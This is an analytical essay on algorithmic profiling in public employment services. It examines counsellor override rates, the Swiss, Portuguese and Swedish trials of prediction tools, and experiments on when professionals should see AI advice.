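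A low override rate does mean that counsellors openly correct few of the system's results. If Polish counsellors privately thought one profile in ten was wrong, they formally changed at most 6% of those profiles. In the Austrian pilot, AMS only asked counsellors for their assessments, and these differed from the algorithm's in a quarter of cases. The two systems are too different to compare directly, but people evidently disagree more readily when disagreeing has no downside for them.

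Green (2022) proposes that agencies should have to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Three checks would help to separate the possible explanations for a low override rate:

| If the low rate reflects... | Counsellor's judgement before seeing the result | Practice files containing deliberate errors | Repeat interview by an independent interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
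| An accurate system | Usually matches it | Counsellors catch most errors | Much the same answers |
| A rubber stamp | Often differs from it | Counsellors miss most errors | Differences in no particular direction |
| Hidden workarounds | Usually matches the final result | Counsellors often change the answers instead of the result | Differences that tend to change the result |

The checks need a standard for what counts as a wrong profile, and Poland's was unclear. The law said that help should suit a person's needs, but the ministry had tuned the formula to sort people into three groups in fixed proportions, so a profile could follow the formula and still not suit the client.

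Agencies could learn more from records they already hold. If counsellors adjust answers to reach a particular profile, unusually many clients should have scores just on the preferred side of a cut-off. A log of edits would show whether counsellors changed answers after seeing the result. The Polish ministry wrote a report on counsellors' reasons for changing profiles in 2014, but typed reasons exist only for cases where a counsellor overrode the profile. To find out whether paperwork was holding counsellors back, the ministry could have stopped requiring written justifications in randomly chosen offices and compared override rates there with those in other offices.

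## How does seeing the prediction change a counsellor's judgement and effort?

An override rate reflects only counsellors' final choices. A counsellor who never overrides the system may still think differently about a client after seeing a prediction, or meet that client sooner. Detecting such changes requires comparing clients whose counsellors had access to a prediction with similar clients whose counsellors did not. Researchers have done this twice in Switzerland. Counsellors largely ignored the system in 2005, but in 2013 and 2014 they responded to it, though not in the way their agency had hoped.

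### The Fribourg experiment

The employment service of the canton of Fribourg tried out a system that predicted how many days each new job seeker would be unemployed. The service wanted counsellors to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment early and give them more support. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses data on 3,183 people who registered between October 2013 and February 2014 and their 86 counsellors.

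At the first meeting, usually two or three weeks after registration, the counsellor rated factors such as the job seeker's motivation, self-confidence and application documents, and estimated how long the person would take to find work. The system combined the ratings with administrative records, about 250 variables, using a separate model for each combination of sex, age band and language region. It then showed each counsellor the prediction for a random half of their clients, as a second opinion on a coloured "barometer". It also computed predictions for the other half but did not display them. About three months later, counsellors gave a new estimate, but both estimates exist for only 1,174 job seekers.

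Every counsellor had clients in both groups, so differences between strict and lenient counsellors could not distort the comparison. But a counsellor with a full diary has to take the time for an extra meeting from someone else, perhaps a client in the comparison group. The gap between the groups would then exaggerate how much extra attention the predictions produced.

The predictions were poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the counsellors' own estimates. Both underestimated unemployment durations on average, the system by 65 days and the counsellors by 82. In about 60% of cases the prediction would still have moved the counsellor's estimate in the right direction, but the counsellors' estimates were so low that a higher number would often have been an improvement, whatever it was based on. The trial is therefore better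 evidence of how counsellors react to a prediction than of what a good prediction could achieve.

### What counsellors did differently

Across all clients, Arni and Körtner could not distinguish the effect of showing the prediction from chance. Differences appear only when clients are divided into three groups by predicted duration. The figures below compare clients whose counsellors saw the prediction with those whose counsellors did not. The figures for the three groups are sums of the published coefficients.

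| Effect of showing the prediction | All clients | Predicted 90 days or less | Predicted 91–180 days | Predicted over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the counsellor's estimate | −8 days | −24 days | −6 days | +3 days |
| Second meeting within 30 days | +0.9 points | +5.9 points | −1.1 points | −1.5 points |
| In work within 3 months | +1.5 points | +6.6 points | −0.8 points | −0.7 points |
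| In work within 12 months | +2.2 points | +5.0 points | +2.7 points | −0.8 points |

Counsellors gave extra early meetings to people with short predictions, who already had good prospects, but none to the people the service wanted to help. The gap between the short and middle groups is statistically significant for meetings (7.0 points) and for exits within three months (7.4 points), but not for the counsellors' estimates or for exits within twelve months. Counsellors in both halves of the trial had revised their estimates by the second survey, since they had had three months to see how the search was going.

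If the three-month effect is real and the twelve-month effect is not, counsellors mostly helped people who would have found work within the year anyway to find it sooner. That would still save some benefit payments, and Arni and Körtner found no sign that it led to worse jobs. Earnings over the following two years were similar in the two groups, as was the share of people who registered as unemployed again. Counsellors did not noticeably change how many people they sent on support programmes, how many applications they required or how often they imposed sanctions.

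Among people with short predictions, about 6 more in 100 had an early second meeting and nearly 7 more in 100 were in work within three months. If the extra meetings were the only cause of the extra jobs, almost every one would have had to lead to a job. More probably, an early second meeting was one sign of greater attention in general, or chance inflated one of the figures. Job seekers with short predictions also seem to have lowered the monthly wage they would accept by about 360 francs more than the comparison group, but that estimate is very imprecise.

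The findings could be due to chance, because the analysis covers many outcomes in several groups. Arni (2026) wrote the trial's public registry entry, *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers*, twelve years after the data were collected, so it is not evidence that the researchers chose these comparisons in advance. In the comparisons' favour, the dividing lines between groups, at 90 and 180 days, roughly follow the colours on the barometer. Arni and Körtner also found effects in the same direction when they replaced the three groups with continuous measures of the prediction, although the simplest version, a straight line, gave no significant result for meetings.

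### A prediction as a benchmark for blame

Arni and Körtner attribute the result to how supervisors judge counsellors. Swiss employment offices are rated on a performance index. Half of it depends on how many days of benefit their clients draw, and the rest on long-term unemployment, exhausted benefits and repeat registrations. In a survey published in 2013, 23% of counsellors had written targets linked to the index, and another 57% had no formal targets but discussed their results with a supervisor.

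Suppose a client is still out of work after five months. Without a prediction, the counsellor can say that the case was difficult, and the supervisor has little evidence against this. If the file contains a prediction of 80 days, the delay looks more like the counsellor's fault. A prediction of 300 days would make it look less so.

In the model, a counsellor chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 to make the following sum as large as possible:

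−αb(1 − e) − (β/2)e² − γB

Here *b* is the number of days the counsellor expects the client to be unemployed without extra effort, after taking the prediction into account. Effort reduces this to b(1 − e). The three terms are, in order, the cost of a long spell of unemployment, the cost of the effort, and blame. *B* equals 1 if the expected duration exceeds a benchmark, κp, and 0 otherwise, where *p* is the prediction and κ measures how lenient the supervisor is.

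Without the blame term, the best effort is αb/β, which rises with the counsellor's expectation, *b*. The service was counting on a long prediction to raise that expectation and therefore effort. With the blame term, the counsellor also has a reason to reach the minimum effort that meets the benchmark, 1 − κp/b, where *p* is the prediction. This adds pressure only when the prediction is short relative to the counsellor's expectation. If κ is 1 and the counsellor expects 100 days, meeting the benchmark requires an effort of 0.2 when the prediction is 80 days and none when it is 120.

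If the counsellor expects 200 days and the prediction is 80, meeting the benchmark takes an effort of 0.6, which may be more than avoiding the blame is worth. A second version of the model includes luck, so effort changes only the probability of missing the benchmark. An extra hour then reduces the chance of blame most when the expected duration is close to the benchmark, and little when the client will almost certainly find work in time or almost certainly won't.

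The model implies that counsellors should react most when the system predicts a short spell and they expect one too, and they did. Showing the prediction raised the share of these clients with an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points. The other results fit the model less well. When the system predicted a short spell, the effect was zero if the counsellor expected 91 to 180 days, but about 6 points if the counsellor expected more than 180 days, where the model implies the weakest response. When the system predicted a medium-length spell and the counsellor expected one too, the share with an early meeting fell by 7 points. The blame term does not explain that fall, though counsellors' full schedules might. These groups are small, so the irregularities may be noise.

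### Other explanations

The most obvious alternative explanation is cream-skimming, which the Polish manager called "picking raisins", but evidence from the comparison group counts against it. Arni and Körtner reason that cream-skimming counsellors would favour promising clients with or without a prediction. In the comparison group, counsellors held early second meetings no more often with people they expected to find work quickly than with others. This matched official guidelines, which asked for a meeting at least every two months with the most employable clients and one or two a month with most others. The same evidence counts against the idea that counsellors simply prefer cooperative, motivated clients.

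However, this does not rule out a cream-skimmer who is unsure which clients are easy. Such a counsellor might act on their own estimate only once the system's prediction matched it, which would also produce the 13-point rise. Arni and Körtner did not measure how certain counsellors were of their estimates.

Some evidence from Denmark goes against this version. Petersen's *Decision-Support Systems at the Frontline* reports a preregistered survey experiment with 772 counsellors from 39 unemployment agencies. Predictions changed how counsellors assessed clients and would treat them, and the effects depended on whether the case was simple or complex. In most cases a prediction made counsellors less certain of their own assessment, even when it confirmed that assessment. If counsellors in Fribourg reacted in the same way, greater confidence can't explain the extra meetings. But counsellors may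 respond differently in a survey than they do at work.

A prediction might also help counsellors avoid blame for their decisions. Arni and Körtner cite research on bail decisions in the United States suggesting that judges follow an algorithm's recommendation partly because it shields them from blame if the defendant reoffends. The Fribourg system made no recommendations, but a prediction of long unemployment could still have given a counsellor an excuse to neglect a difficult client. However, the number of early meetings with such clients hardly fell.

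The weakest part of the blame explanation is its central assumption, that supervisors looked at the predictions when they judged counsellors' work. Arni and Körtner provide no observations of this. Supervisors were at least involved in the project. Most counsellors at first refused to fill in the extra questionnaire, which they found slow and repetitive, until supervisors made it almost compulsory. Counsellors may well have concluded that they were being watched. An agency could test the explanation by hiding the predictions from randomly chosen supervisors. If blame is the cause, the extra meetings should disappear in those supervisors' teams.

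Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly attached suggested completion dates to cases at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The dates raised the share of cases completed on time by about 4 percentage points, so a visible date can evidently change what officials do first. But a counsellor has only modest influence over when an employer hires someone, much less than an analyst has over when a file is finished.

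### The earlier trial, in which counsellors mostly didn't look

The system that Switzerland tested in 2005, described in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009), did more than predict unemployment. It estimated how many months of stable employment each client would have over the following year under each available programme, counting a job as stable if it lasted at least three months. In one example from the paper, the estimates were 6.7 months with no programme at present, 6.1 with computer training, 4.1 with language training and 2.7 with a job-search course. The screen showed the best options in green and the worst in red. The researchers had estimated the effects from the records of 460,442 earlier job seekers and updated the predictions every two weeks.

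The researchers randomly gave 146 regular counsellors, about half of those in the participating offices, access to the website, and 137 formed the comparison group. They randomised counsellors rather than clients because a counsellor who saw predictions for some clients might apply what they learned to others. This could have happened in the Fribourg trial, and it would have made the effect of the predictions look smaller than it was.

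Counsellors kept full discretion and opened the predictions for only 37% of the job seekers in the treatment group. Hardly anyone in Geneva used the system. Elsewhere, 21 of the 142 counsellors with access and clients never opened a prediction. Use declined over the roughly six-month trial.

The programme a client received within 90 days, counting "no programme" as an option, matched the system's top recommendation in 12% of cases. The figure was the same in the comparison group, whose counsellors could not see the recommendations. Picking at random from the six to eight options would have matched in about 13% to 17% of cases. Prior agreement with the recommendations therefore does not explain why counsellors ignored the website.

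Behncke and colleagues found no sign that the predictions influenced even the counsellors who opened them. They used the random assignment to check whether counsellors who didn't open the predictions had diluted an effect on those who did. If opening a prediction had led counsellors to follow the top recommendation in an extra 10 of every 100 cases, the match rate for the whole group would have risen by 3.7 points (37% of 10), to nearly 16%. It did not rise, and more careful versions of the calculation produced much the same result.

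Behncke and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Counsellors may have trusted their own experience more than a statistical estimate, or been unwilling to cooperate with a tool that could later restrict their discretion. The second reason has a precedent in Canada, where an advisory system never came into use, partly because frontline staff saw it as a threat to their jobs. The researchers suggest paying counsellors a bonus for following the recommendations during a pilot. That would help show whether the recommended programmes work, but not whether counsellors found the advice worth taking.

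The two Swiss trials conflict less than they appear to. Counsellors did not change how they used support programmes in either trial. In Fribourg they changed the timing of meetings, which the earlier researchers did not measure. A counsellor can bring a meeting forward without changing their view of what the client needs, but following a recommended programme often means abandoning that view. The Fribourg prediction also appeared routinely during the first meeting, after a form that supervisors required, while the 2005 prediction was on a separate website that counsellors had to log in to and were not required to use.

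### Should the counsellor see the prediction first?

The developer of Austria's system warned against letting its prediction, meant as a second opinion, become the first opinion. In the Fribourg trial, counsellors always gave their own estimate before seeing a prediction, so the trial cannot show whether the order mattered. The best experiments on the effect of order come from medicine.

Seeing the prediction first may anchor a counsellor's judgement, because people tend to stay close to the first figure or opinion they encounter. Early experiments on the order of advice used lay participants and gave mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on an AI system's wrong advice when they had to answer before seeing it. Green and Chen found only marginal gains in accuracy from a similar rule, and another team detected no effect. Other ways of making people think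 for themselves, such as showing the advice only on request or after a delay, improved decisions but took more time.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays of 40 dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI system's assessment together with the image. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the assessment, and could then revise their diagnosis. When the system flagged a finding, 71% of the diagnoses in the first group agreed, compared with 65% in the second. The difference came mainly from findings that did not need urgent care. For critical findings it was two points (67% against 65%), perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

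Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 91% for those who saw the advice at once and 90% for those who answered first. It is also a poor guide here, because only 7% of the possible findings were present. A more useful comparison covers the findings on which experts seldom disagree, and separates good advice from bad:

| | Advice seen at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist correct when the system was right | 96% | 94% |
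| Radiologist correct when the system was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Seeing the advice at once gains two points when the system is right and loses four when it is wrong. Taken at face value, these figures favour showing the advice at once if the system is right more than two-thirds of the time, and otherwise asking for a diagnosis first. The exact threshold means little, because the differences are small and the experiment had only 19 people. But whether anchoring helps or harms does depend on how good the adviser is, so an agency with a system as weak as Fribourg's has little reason to show its output first.

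Answering first also has drawbacks. Once the eight radiologists had committed to a diagnosis, they seldom reconsidered it, although the system was more accurate than they were. They changed just 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the system. They also found the advice less useful, and were less inclined to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. But they took no longer than the other group, with both averaging about 190 seconds per image.

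### What newer experiments add

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a conversational system, a customised version of GPT-4. They gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases based on real patients, and other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had produced them. Some participants used the system from the start. The rest first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then pasted their answers into the system, which gave its own analysis, compared it with theirs and critiqued both.

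The physicians scored 75% before they consulted the system and 82% afterwards, while those who used it from the start scored 85%. The three-point difference between 82% and 85% could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Using the system from the start raised scores by 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which would matter most to a patient. The system scored 87% by itself, so physicians usually did well to stay close to its answers.

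These physicians revised their answers much more readily than the radiologists had. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and fell in 12. One reason may be that they received arguments they could examine, whereas the radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence score. The physicians also had to state whether they were keeping or revising each answer. Requiring people to make a first judgement may therefore entrench it less if they must then respond to the disagreement.

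Everett and colleagues also found that the system anchored on physicians' answers, although they had instructed it to analyse each case before considering them. When it received those answers, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of the sampled cases. When it went first, the figure was only 3%, measured against diagnoses that physicians had reached without it. A second opinion that starts from the first is not independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that both are right. An agency that used a conversational system for second opinions would need to withhold the counsellor's view until the system had produced its own.

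Conventional profiling models can have a milder form of this problem. In Fribourg, as in Austria, counsellors supplied some of the inputs, although the predictions and the counsellors' estimates were barely correlated.

None of these experiments measured how professionals divided their time among clients. Requiring counsellors to make a judgement before seeing the prediction may limit anchoring, but it did not stop Fribourg's counsellors from shifting their effort. If they did so because they feared blame, the remedy is to change what supervisors can see and how they use it, and changing when counsellors see the prediction would make little difference.

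### Explanations can make advice harder to weigh

The Portuguese experiment on explanations also used working counsellors. Wan and colleagues ran it in six job centres from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors first had to assess each client's risk of long-term unemployment themselves. They then saw the machine-learning model's rating and score, and could keep that rating or replace it with their own. In three centres, 79 counsellors also saw an explanation, while 77 in the other three did not.

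The explanations used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each of the client's characteristics. For a high-risk client, counsellors saw the six characteristics that had raised the risk most. For a low-risk client, they saw the six that had lowered it most, and for a medium-risk client, three of each. Counsellors made worse decisions when the list included a characteristic whose effect contradicted their beliefs. Each group had only three centres, so differences between centres could account for some of the gap between the groups. Those differences are less likely to distort the effects of particular characteristics within the explained cases.

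An explanation that agrees with a counsellor's beliefs can also mislead. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* describes how such explanations increased counsellors' confidence without good reason. In the Danish research, even a confirming prediction lowered certainty, but Petersen examined the effect of information from a system, while the Portuguese researchers examined the effect of adding an explanation to a prediction. A prediction without an explanation may raise doubts about its basis even when it matches a counsellor's view, and a familiar reason may settle those doubts.

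### Keeping the two judgements apart

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently, so nobody has to weigh the system's advice. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in every dataset they tested, and in almost all comparisons where the advice came with an explanation. The researchers attribute the advantage to people's limited ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

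Having a second counsellor settle disagreements between the first counsellor and the system can produce more correct decisions than following the system alone, but only if the counsellors are accurate enough. Suppose the question has two possible answers, the system is right in 80% of cases, each counsellor is right in 70%, and their errors are unrelated. The first counsellor and the system are both right in 56% of cases and disagree in 38%. The second counsellor settles 70% of the disagreements correctly, so the final decision is right in 82.6% of cases, slightly more than with the system alone. If each counsellor is right in only 60% of cases, the total falls to 74.4%, below the 80% the agency would get by always following the system.

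The procedure also needs staff. In the first example, 1,000 clients would require 380 second assessments. They would require 250 at the rate of disagreement in Austria's pilot, which was one case in four. Services that already struggle to give every client one proper meeting could probably do this only for a few decisions, such as refusing someone an expensive training course.

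## When counsellors and the system disagree, who is right?

Austria's AMS did not report who had been right when counsellors in its pilot disagreed with the algorithm. Finding out requires comparing what happened to each client with what would have happened under the other decision. Suppose a system recommends a programme for 200 people. Their counsellor puts 160 of them on it and leaves the other 40 to look for work alone, and 28 of the 40 find a job. That 70% success rate doesn't show whether the overrides helped. If 80% of the 40 (32 people) would have found work with the programme, the overrides left four fewer people in work. If only 60% (24 people) would have, the overrides put four more people in work. The agency's records can't show which is true, because none of the 40 attended the programme.

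We see a client's outcome only under the decision that was taken. Economists call this the selective labels problem, and comparing the 40 with the 160 does not solve it. If half of the 160 found work, that may be because the counsellor kept the most employable people off the programme, or because the programme held people back.

A counsellor can also be right that a client is likely to find work alone, but wrong to keep them off the programme. Suppose 55% of the 200 would have found work if they had all searched alone. More than 55% of the counsellor's 40 did, so the counsellor was good at spotting people who could manage without help. If the programme would have raised their chances to 80%, keeping them off it still meant that fewer of them found work.

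### The Swedish system and its override rules

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, avoided much of the problem. She studied 130,705 decisions that 892 counsellors at Sweden's public employment service made in 2022. Clients had no personal counsellor. They registered online and picked a free slot for a remote meeting, and the agency gave the slot to whichever counsellor was available. Clients' characteristics, such as age, education and country of birth, did not jointly predict whether they met a counsellor who often overrode the system, so the allocation was close to random. Differences in outcomes between counsellors' clients should therefore come mostly from the counsellors' decisions.

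Those decisions were also unusually narrow. The counsellors mainly decided who would get a programme. After reforms that began in 2019, private firms provided most job-search help, and a separate unit checked whether clients were applying for jobs.

The system used 26 inputs, including age, disability, desired occupation, past unemployment, and the income and unemployment levels of the client's postal area. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, describe the model as a neural network trained on 1.1 million past profiles. It scored each client's likelihood of finding work within six months. The agency compared the score with a cut-off, which rose once a client had been out of work for some months. It then used the result to recommend that the client search alone with digital tools, get job-search assistance from a private provider, or get intensive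 support such as training or a language course. Counsellors saw the recommendation but not the score.

The agency reported that the system classified 68% of past cases correctly, against 57% for random classification. Berman and colleagues point out that labelling everybody as needing support would have been correct in 82% of cases, because most people in the agency's data did not find work within six months. (Rambjer's clients had better prospects, partly because she left out local offices, which handle harder cases.) The agency could not afford to support everybody, but the comparison makes 68% look less impressive. The training data were also faulty. Staff who checked files by hand found that 20–25% mentioned a job or full-time studies that the agency's register had missed.

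The rules for overriding the system depended on the direction of the change. Counsellors needed a committee's approval to move anyone into job-search assistance. To move someone out, they had to record a reason, which they did 3,161 times, usually in their own words. They could switch clients between searching alone and intensive support without either. They could also change a recommendation without overriding it, by correcting a client's details and running the system again. About 5% of first-meeting runs changed the recommendation.

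The table covers a slightly larger sample of 131,363 decisions.

| System recommended | Counsellor chose search alone | Counsellor chose job-search assistance | Counsellor chose intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job-search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

The two zeros suggest that the approval rule worked as a ban. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of how the agency explained these decisions, also cites interviews showing that some counsellors were reluctant to ask for exceptions because the agency rarely granted them.

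Counsellors with more freedom to override the system did so more often. Counting only the choice between searching alone and any programme, they overrode 13.5% of recommendations, compared with 0.58% in Poland's early figures. They rejected about 9% of recommendations to search alone and 54% of recommendations for a programme. The recommendation seems to have made no difference for clients near the cut-off. Those just above and just below it received opposite recommendations, but counsellors were about equally likely to let them search alone.

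Some of these overrides may not have been decisions. The agency did not record assignments directly, so Rambjer inferred many of them from whether a client started a programme within three months. A client who accepted intensive support but found a job before it began would count as an override.

### Need and benefit

The Swedish government wants the agency to give priority to people who are, or may become, long-term unemployed. It also wants more people to find work. Rambjer writes the value of giving a client a programme as

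α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)(y₁ − y₀)

Here y₀ is the client's chance of finding work without the programme and y₁ is the chance with it. The first bracket measures need, and the second measures how much the programme would help. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much need counts. Clients get a programme if their total is above a cut-off, which depends on the number of places.

Suppose coaching would raise Marta's chance of finding work from 40% to 60%, and another client Erik's from 10% to 15%. If need is the chance of not finding work without coaching, Erik's need is greater (0.9 against 0.6), but Marta would benefit more (0.20 against 0.05). If need and benefit count equally, Erik's average score is 0.475 and Marta's is 0.40, so Erik gets the place. If need has a weight of less than one-third, Marta gets it. Two counsellors who agree on every forecast can therefore disagree about the decision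 without either making a factual mistake.

The Swedish system estimated only a client's chance of finding work without help. Rambjer proves that ranking clients by that chance serves both aims at every cut-off only if the benefit of a programme always falls as the chance rises. She contrasts this with bail, where detention prevents the most misconduct among the defendants most likely to commit it, so a good forecast of risk is enough. Programmes for job seekers probably don't always help most the people least likely to find work. A typing course, for example, may help someone with one obstacle to employment far more than someone with five. So even if the forecasts were perfect, counsellors could improve decisions by recognising who would benefit.

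### Did programmes reach the people who needed them?

Rambjer measured how well counsellors matched help to need by counting how many of the clients they sent to search alone moved into full-time work within six months. If two counsellors send the same share of clients to search alone, the one with more of those clients finding work has done better at saving programme places for people who need them.

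The same figure can't be calculated directly for the system because of a problem called selective labels. Counsellors put some people on programmes whom the system would have sent to search alone, and nobody knows how those people would have fared alone. Rambjer used a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang had developed for bail decisions. It starts with all the clients above a given score, whom the system would send to search alone if the cut-off were at that score. Suppose some counsellors send 80% of this group to search alone, and 60% of those people find work. Other counsellors send 95%, and 57% of those people find work. A straight line through these two points reaches 56% when everyone searches alone, which is the estimate for the system.

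The method works only if different counsellors see similar clients, which the booking arrangement largely ensured. It also assumes that the line continues unchanged beyond the data. Across all clients, counsellors sent between 71% and 97% to search alone, so the most lenient were already close to 100%. When Rambjer instead filled in the missing outcomes with best-case and worst-case assumptions, the resulting range was too wide to be very useful.

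If counsellors had assigned programme places at random, 55.6% of those searching alone would have found full-time work. The figure would have been 1.8 percentage points higher under the system's allocation, and it was 0.5 points higher under the counsellors' allocation. (At one point the paper's text puts the counsellors below random, which contradicts its table.) The overrides therefore made the allocation 1.3 points less needs-based, and only 20% of counsellors did better than the system.

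The 1.3 points mean that, of every 1,000 clients whom counsellors left to search alone, about 13 more were people who would not find work that way. This does not mean that 13 jobs were lost. Ranking clients by the raw score would have beaten random allocation by 2.8 points. The agency's cut-offs reduced that gain by about one point, nearly as much as the counsellors' overrides did, by favouring people who had been out of work longest over newly unemployed people with poor prospects. The agency may have thought this worthwhile, since long-term unemployed people were among its priorities.

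### Did the overrides help more people into work?

Clients of counsellors who often overrode the system found less work. Compared with never overriding, overriding at the average rate was associated with 1.4 fewer people per 100 in full-time work within six months, or roughly one fewer for every ten overrides, and with clients' earnings about 3% lower over the same period. If counsellors had served need less well because they were giving places to people who would benefit more, these clients should have found more work.

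Some early loss is expected, because people on a course have less time to apply for jobs, and counsellors put about 13% of clients on programmes, compared with 9% if the system had decided. Rambjer attributes most of the loss to which clients the counsellors chose rather than how many. The effect was slightly smaller but remained when she excluded people who were still on a programme six months later.

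The results after twelve months are much less clear. The estimated loss is about 0.7 people per 100, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 to a gain of about 0.7. Fewer than half of the decisions had a full year of follow-up, and vocational training can take longer than that to show benefits. I consider the six-month loss fairly well established and the long-term effect unknown.

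Rambjer also estimated the effect of overrides in each direction separately. Putting someone on a programme against the system's advice appeared to lower their chance of working within six months, and keeping someone off a recommended programme appeared to raise it. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. If they are roughly right, the harmful overrides were the 10,953 that added people to intensive support, and overrides like the one for Marta did no harm.

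### Immigrants and people born in Sweden

The system recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Counsellors chose one for 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives. They narrowed the gap from 9.5 percentage points to 2.6, almost entirely by choosing programmes for more natives.

Rambjer calls the original gap a bias in favour of immigrants, because the two groups' job prospects differed too little to justify it. Her test requires programme places to be inversely proportional to average prospects, so if natives were 1.5 times as likely to find work on their own, immigrants should be 1.5 times as likely to get a programme. But the system recommended programmes for only about 9% of clients, mostly those with very low scores. A modest difference between two groups' averages can become a large one at the bottom of the range, so even a perfect ranking by need could fail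 her test.

The agency's own error rates, which Berman and colleagues partly reconstructed, give a more direct reason for concern. Among people who found work, the system had classified about 48% of the foreign-born as needing support, compared with about 20% of the Swedish-born. Among people who did not find work, it failed to identify 24% of the foreign-born and 46% of the Swedish-born as needing support. Counsellors who added Swedish-born people to programmes were therefore countering a real pattern of errors, although a difference in average prospects between groups is enough to produce such a pattern, as Desiere and colleagues noted of migrants.

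The correction seems to have had a drawback, since more overriding was associated with lower employment among natives after six months. The estimate for immigrants was smaller and indistinguishable from zero. Rambjer concludes that overrides reduced natives' employment but did not affect immigrants'. However, the two estimates are not clearly different from each other, so overrides may have reduced employment in both groups.

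Counsellors did not narrow every gap. The system recommended programmes slightly more often to women than to men (9.7% versus 8.4%), while counsellors gave them more often to men (14.3% versus 12.3%).

### Poor predictions or other aims?

Rambjer argues that poor prediction cannot fully explain why counsellors did worse than the system. If it did, she writes, they should have done worse than random, and they did not. She infers that they also had another aim, most plausibly to pick clients who would benefit, and that they failed at it.

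The inference doesn't follow, because counsellors whose only aim is to serve need, and who predict better than chance but worse than the system, would produce the same pattern. Suppose 500 of 1,000 clients would find work alone, and there are 100 programme places. If the agency assigns the places at random, 450 of the 900 people left to search alone will find work, or 50%. If a system gives 66 of the places to people who need them, 466 of the remaining 900 will find work, or 51.8%. If counsellors with the same aim give 55 places to people who need them, the figure is 455, or 50.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points above random assignment and 1.2 below the system, which is close to the Swedish results, even though these counsellors have no second aim.

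Rambjer also argues from the reasons counsellors had to give when they moved someone out of job-search assistance. For clients whom counsellors sent to search alone, the table compares employment within six months with the 55.6% average.

| Recorded reason | Cases | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job or will start one soon | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
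| Gets help from an employer–union "transition organisation" | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

When counsellors wrote that a client had good prospects, 62% of those clients found full-time work, compared with 55.6% of all clients. This is some evidence that the counsellors could predict who would find work. But those 502 cases are under 3% of all the overrides, and the 55.6% covers all clients rather than only those whom the system recommended for assistance. The paper is also inconsistent, because another of its tables lists only 69 overrides for this reason. In that table, 35% of the clients found work if their counsellor generally did worse than the system, and 56% if their counsellor did better. Neither figure is meaningfully above the average.

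The other reasons support Rambjer's conclusion better, though not quite in the way she proposes. Marta, with her promised job, would belong in the first row, where almost four in five found full-time work. Company board members and people who already had help from a transition organisation were ineligible under the agency's guidelines. A counsellor who applied those guidelines was not forecasting anything, yet the measure of need counts these clients' low employment against the counsellor. Together with the refusals, these cases make up 36% of the table. So counsellors were doing something other than predicting, but much of it was following rules and clients' wishes, both of which Rambjer mentions as possibilities. The table doesn't explain the largest group of overrides, which moved clients from searching alone to intensive support, because counsellors did not have to give reasons for those.

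There is also direct evidence that counsellors failed to identify most of the people who went on to have long spells of unemployment. In a test described by Berman and colleagues, the agency compared counsellors with a simple statistical model. Counsellors identified about 10% of these people, and the model identified about 60%. The model also wrongly flagged about 15% of the others, compared with 3% for counsellors. A counsellor's warning was thus nearly as informative as the model's, but much rarer. In the same Swedish research, adding counsellors' ratings of clients' motivation and skills to the model did not make it more accurate. The counsellors in Fribourg similarly underestimated how long clients would be out of work.

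Both explanations are probably partly right, but the Swedish data cannot show how much of the loss each explains. To find out, the agency could ask counsellors for two forecasts before they see the system's recommendation, one with a programme and one without. If their forecasts without a programme were as good as the system's but their decisions still differed from its recommendations, the cause would have to be their aims, the rules or their beliefs about how much programmes help.

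It is hard to draw lessons from the 20% of counsellors who did better than the system on need. Their clients were more often in full-time work after six months (43% against 37.5%). But Rambjer sorted counsellors using the employment of the clients they had sent to search alone. These were most of their clients, so the sorting itself produces some of the difference. The successful counsellors were not clearly more experienced, and they overrode the system slightly less often (in 12.2% of cases against 13.9%).

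### What counsellors could understand of the output

A counsellor who disagrees with a recommendation needs to know how firm it is. Berman and colleagues give the example of two long-term unemployed people, one with an estimated 5% chance of finding a job and the other with 45%. Under the cut-offs of the time, the system would have classified both as too far from the job market for job-search assistance. The second person was close to the cut-off and so had a much better case for an exception, but the counsellor would have seen the same recommendation for both.

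The agency also did not tell counsellors how the system's accuracy varied between groups. It was 56% for young people and 81% for disabled people, although random classification would have been 80% accurate for disabled people. Of the disabled people who found work within six months, the system had classified almost four in five as needing support. A counsellor who knew this would have had good reason to double-check that classification for a disabled client who seemed employable.

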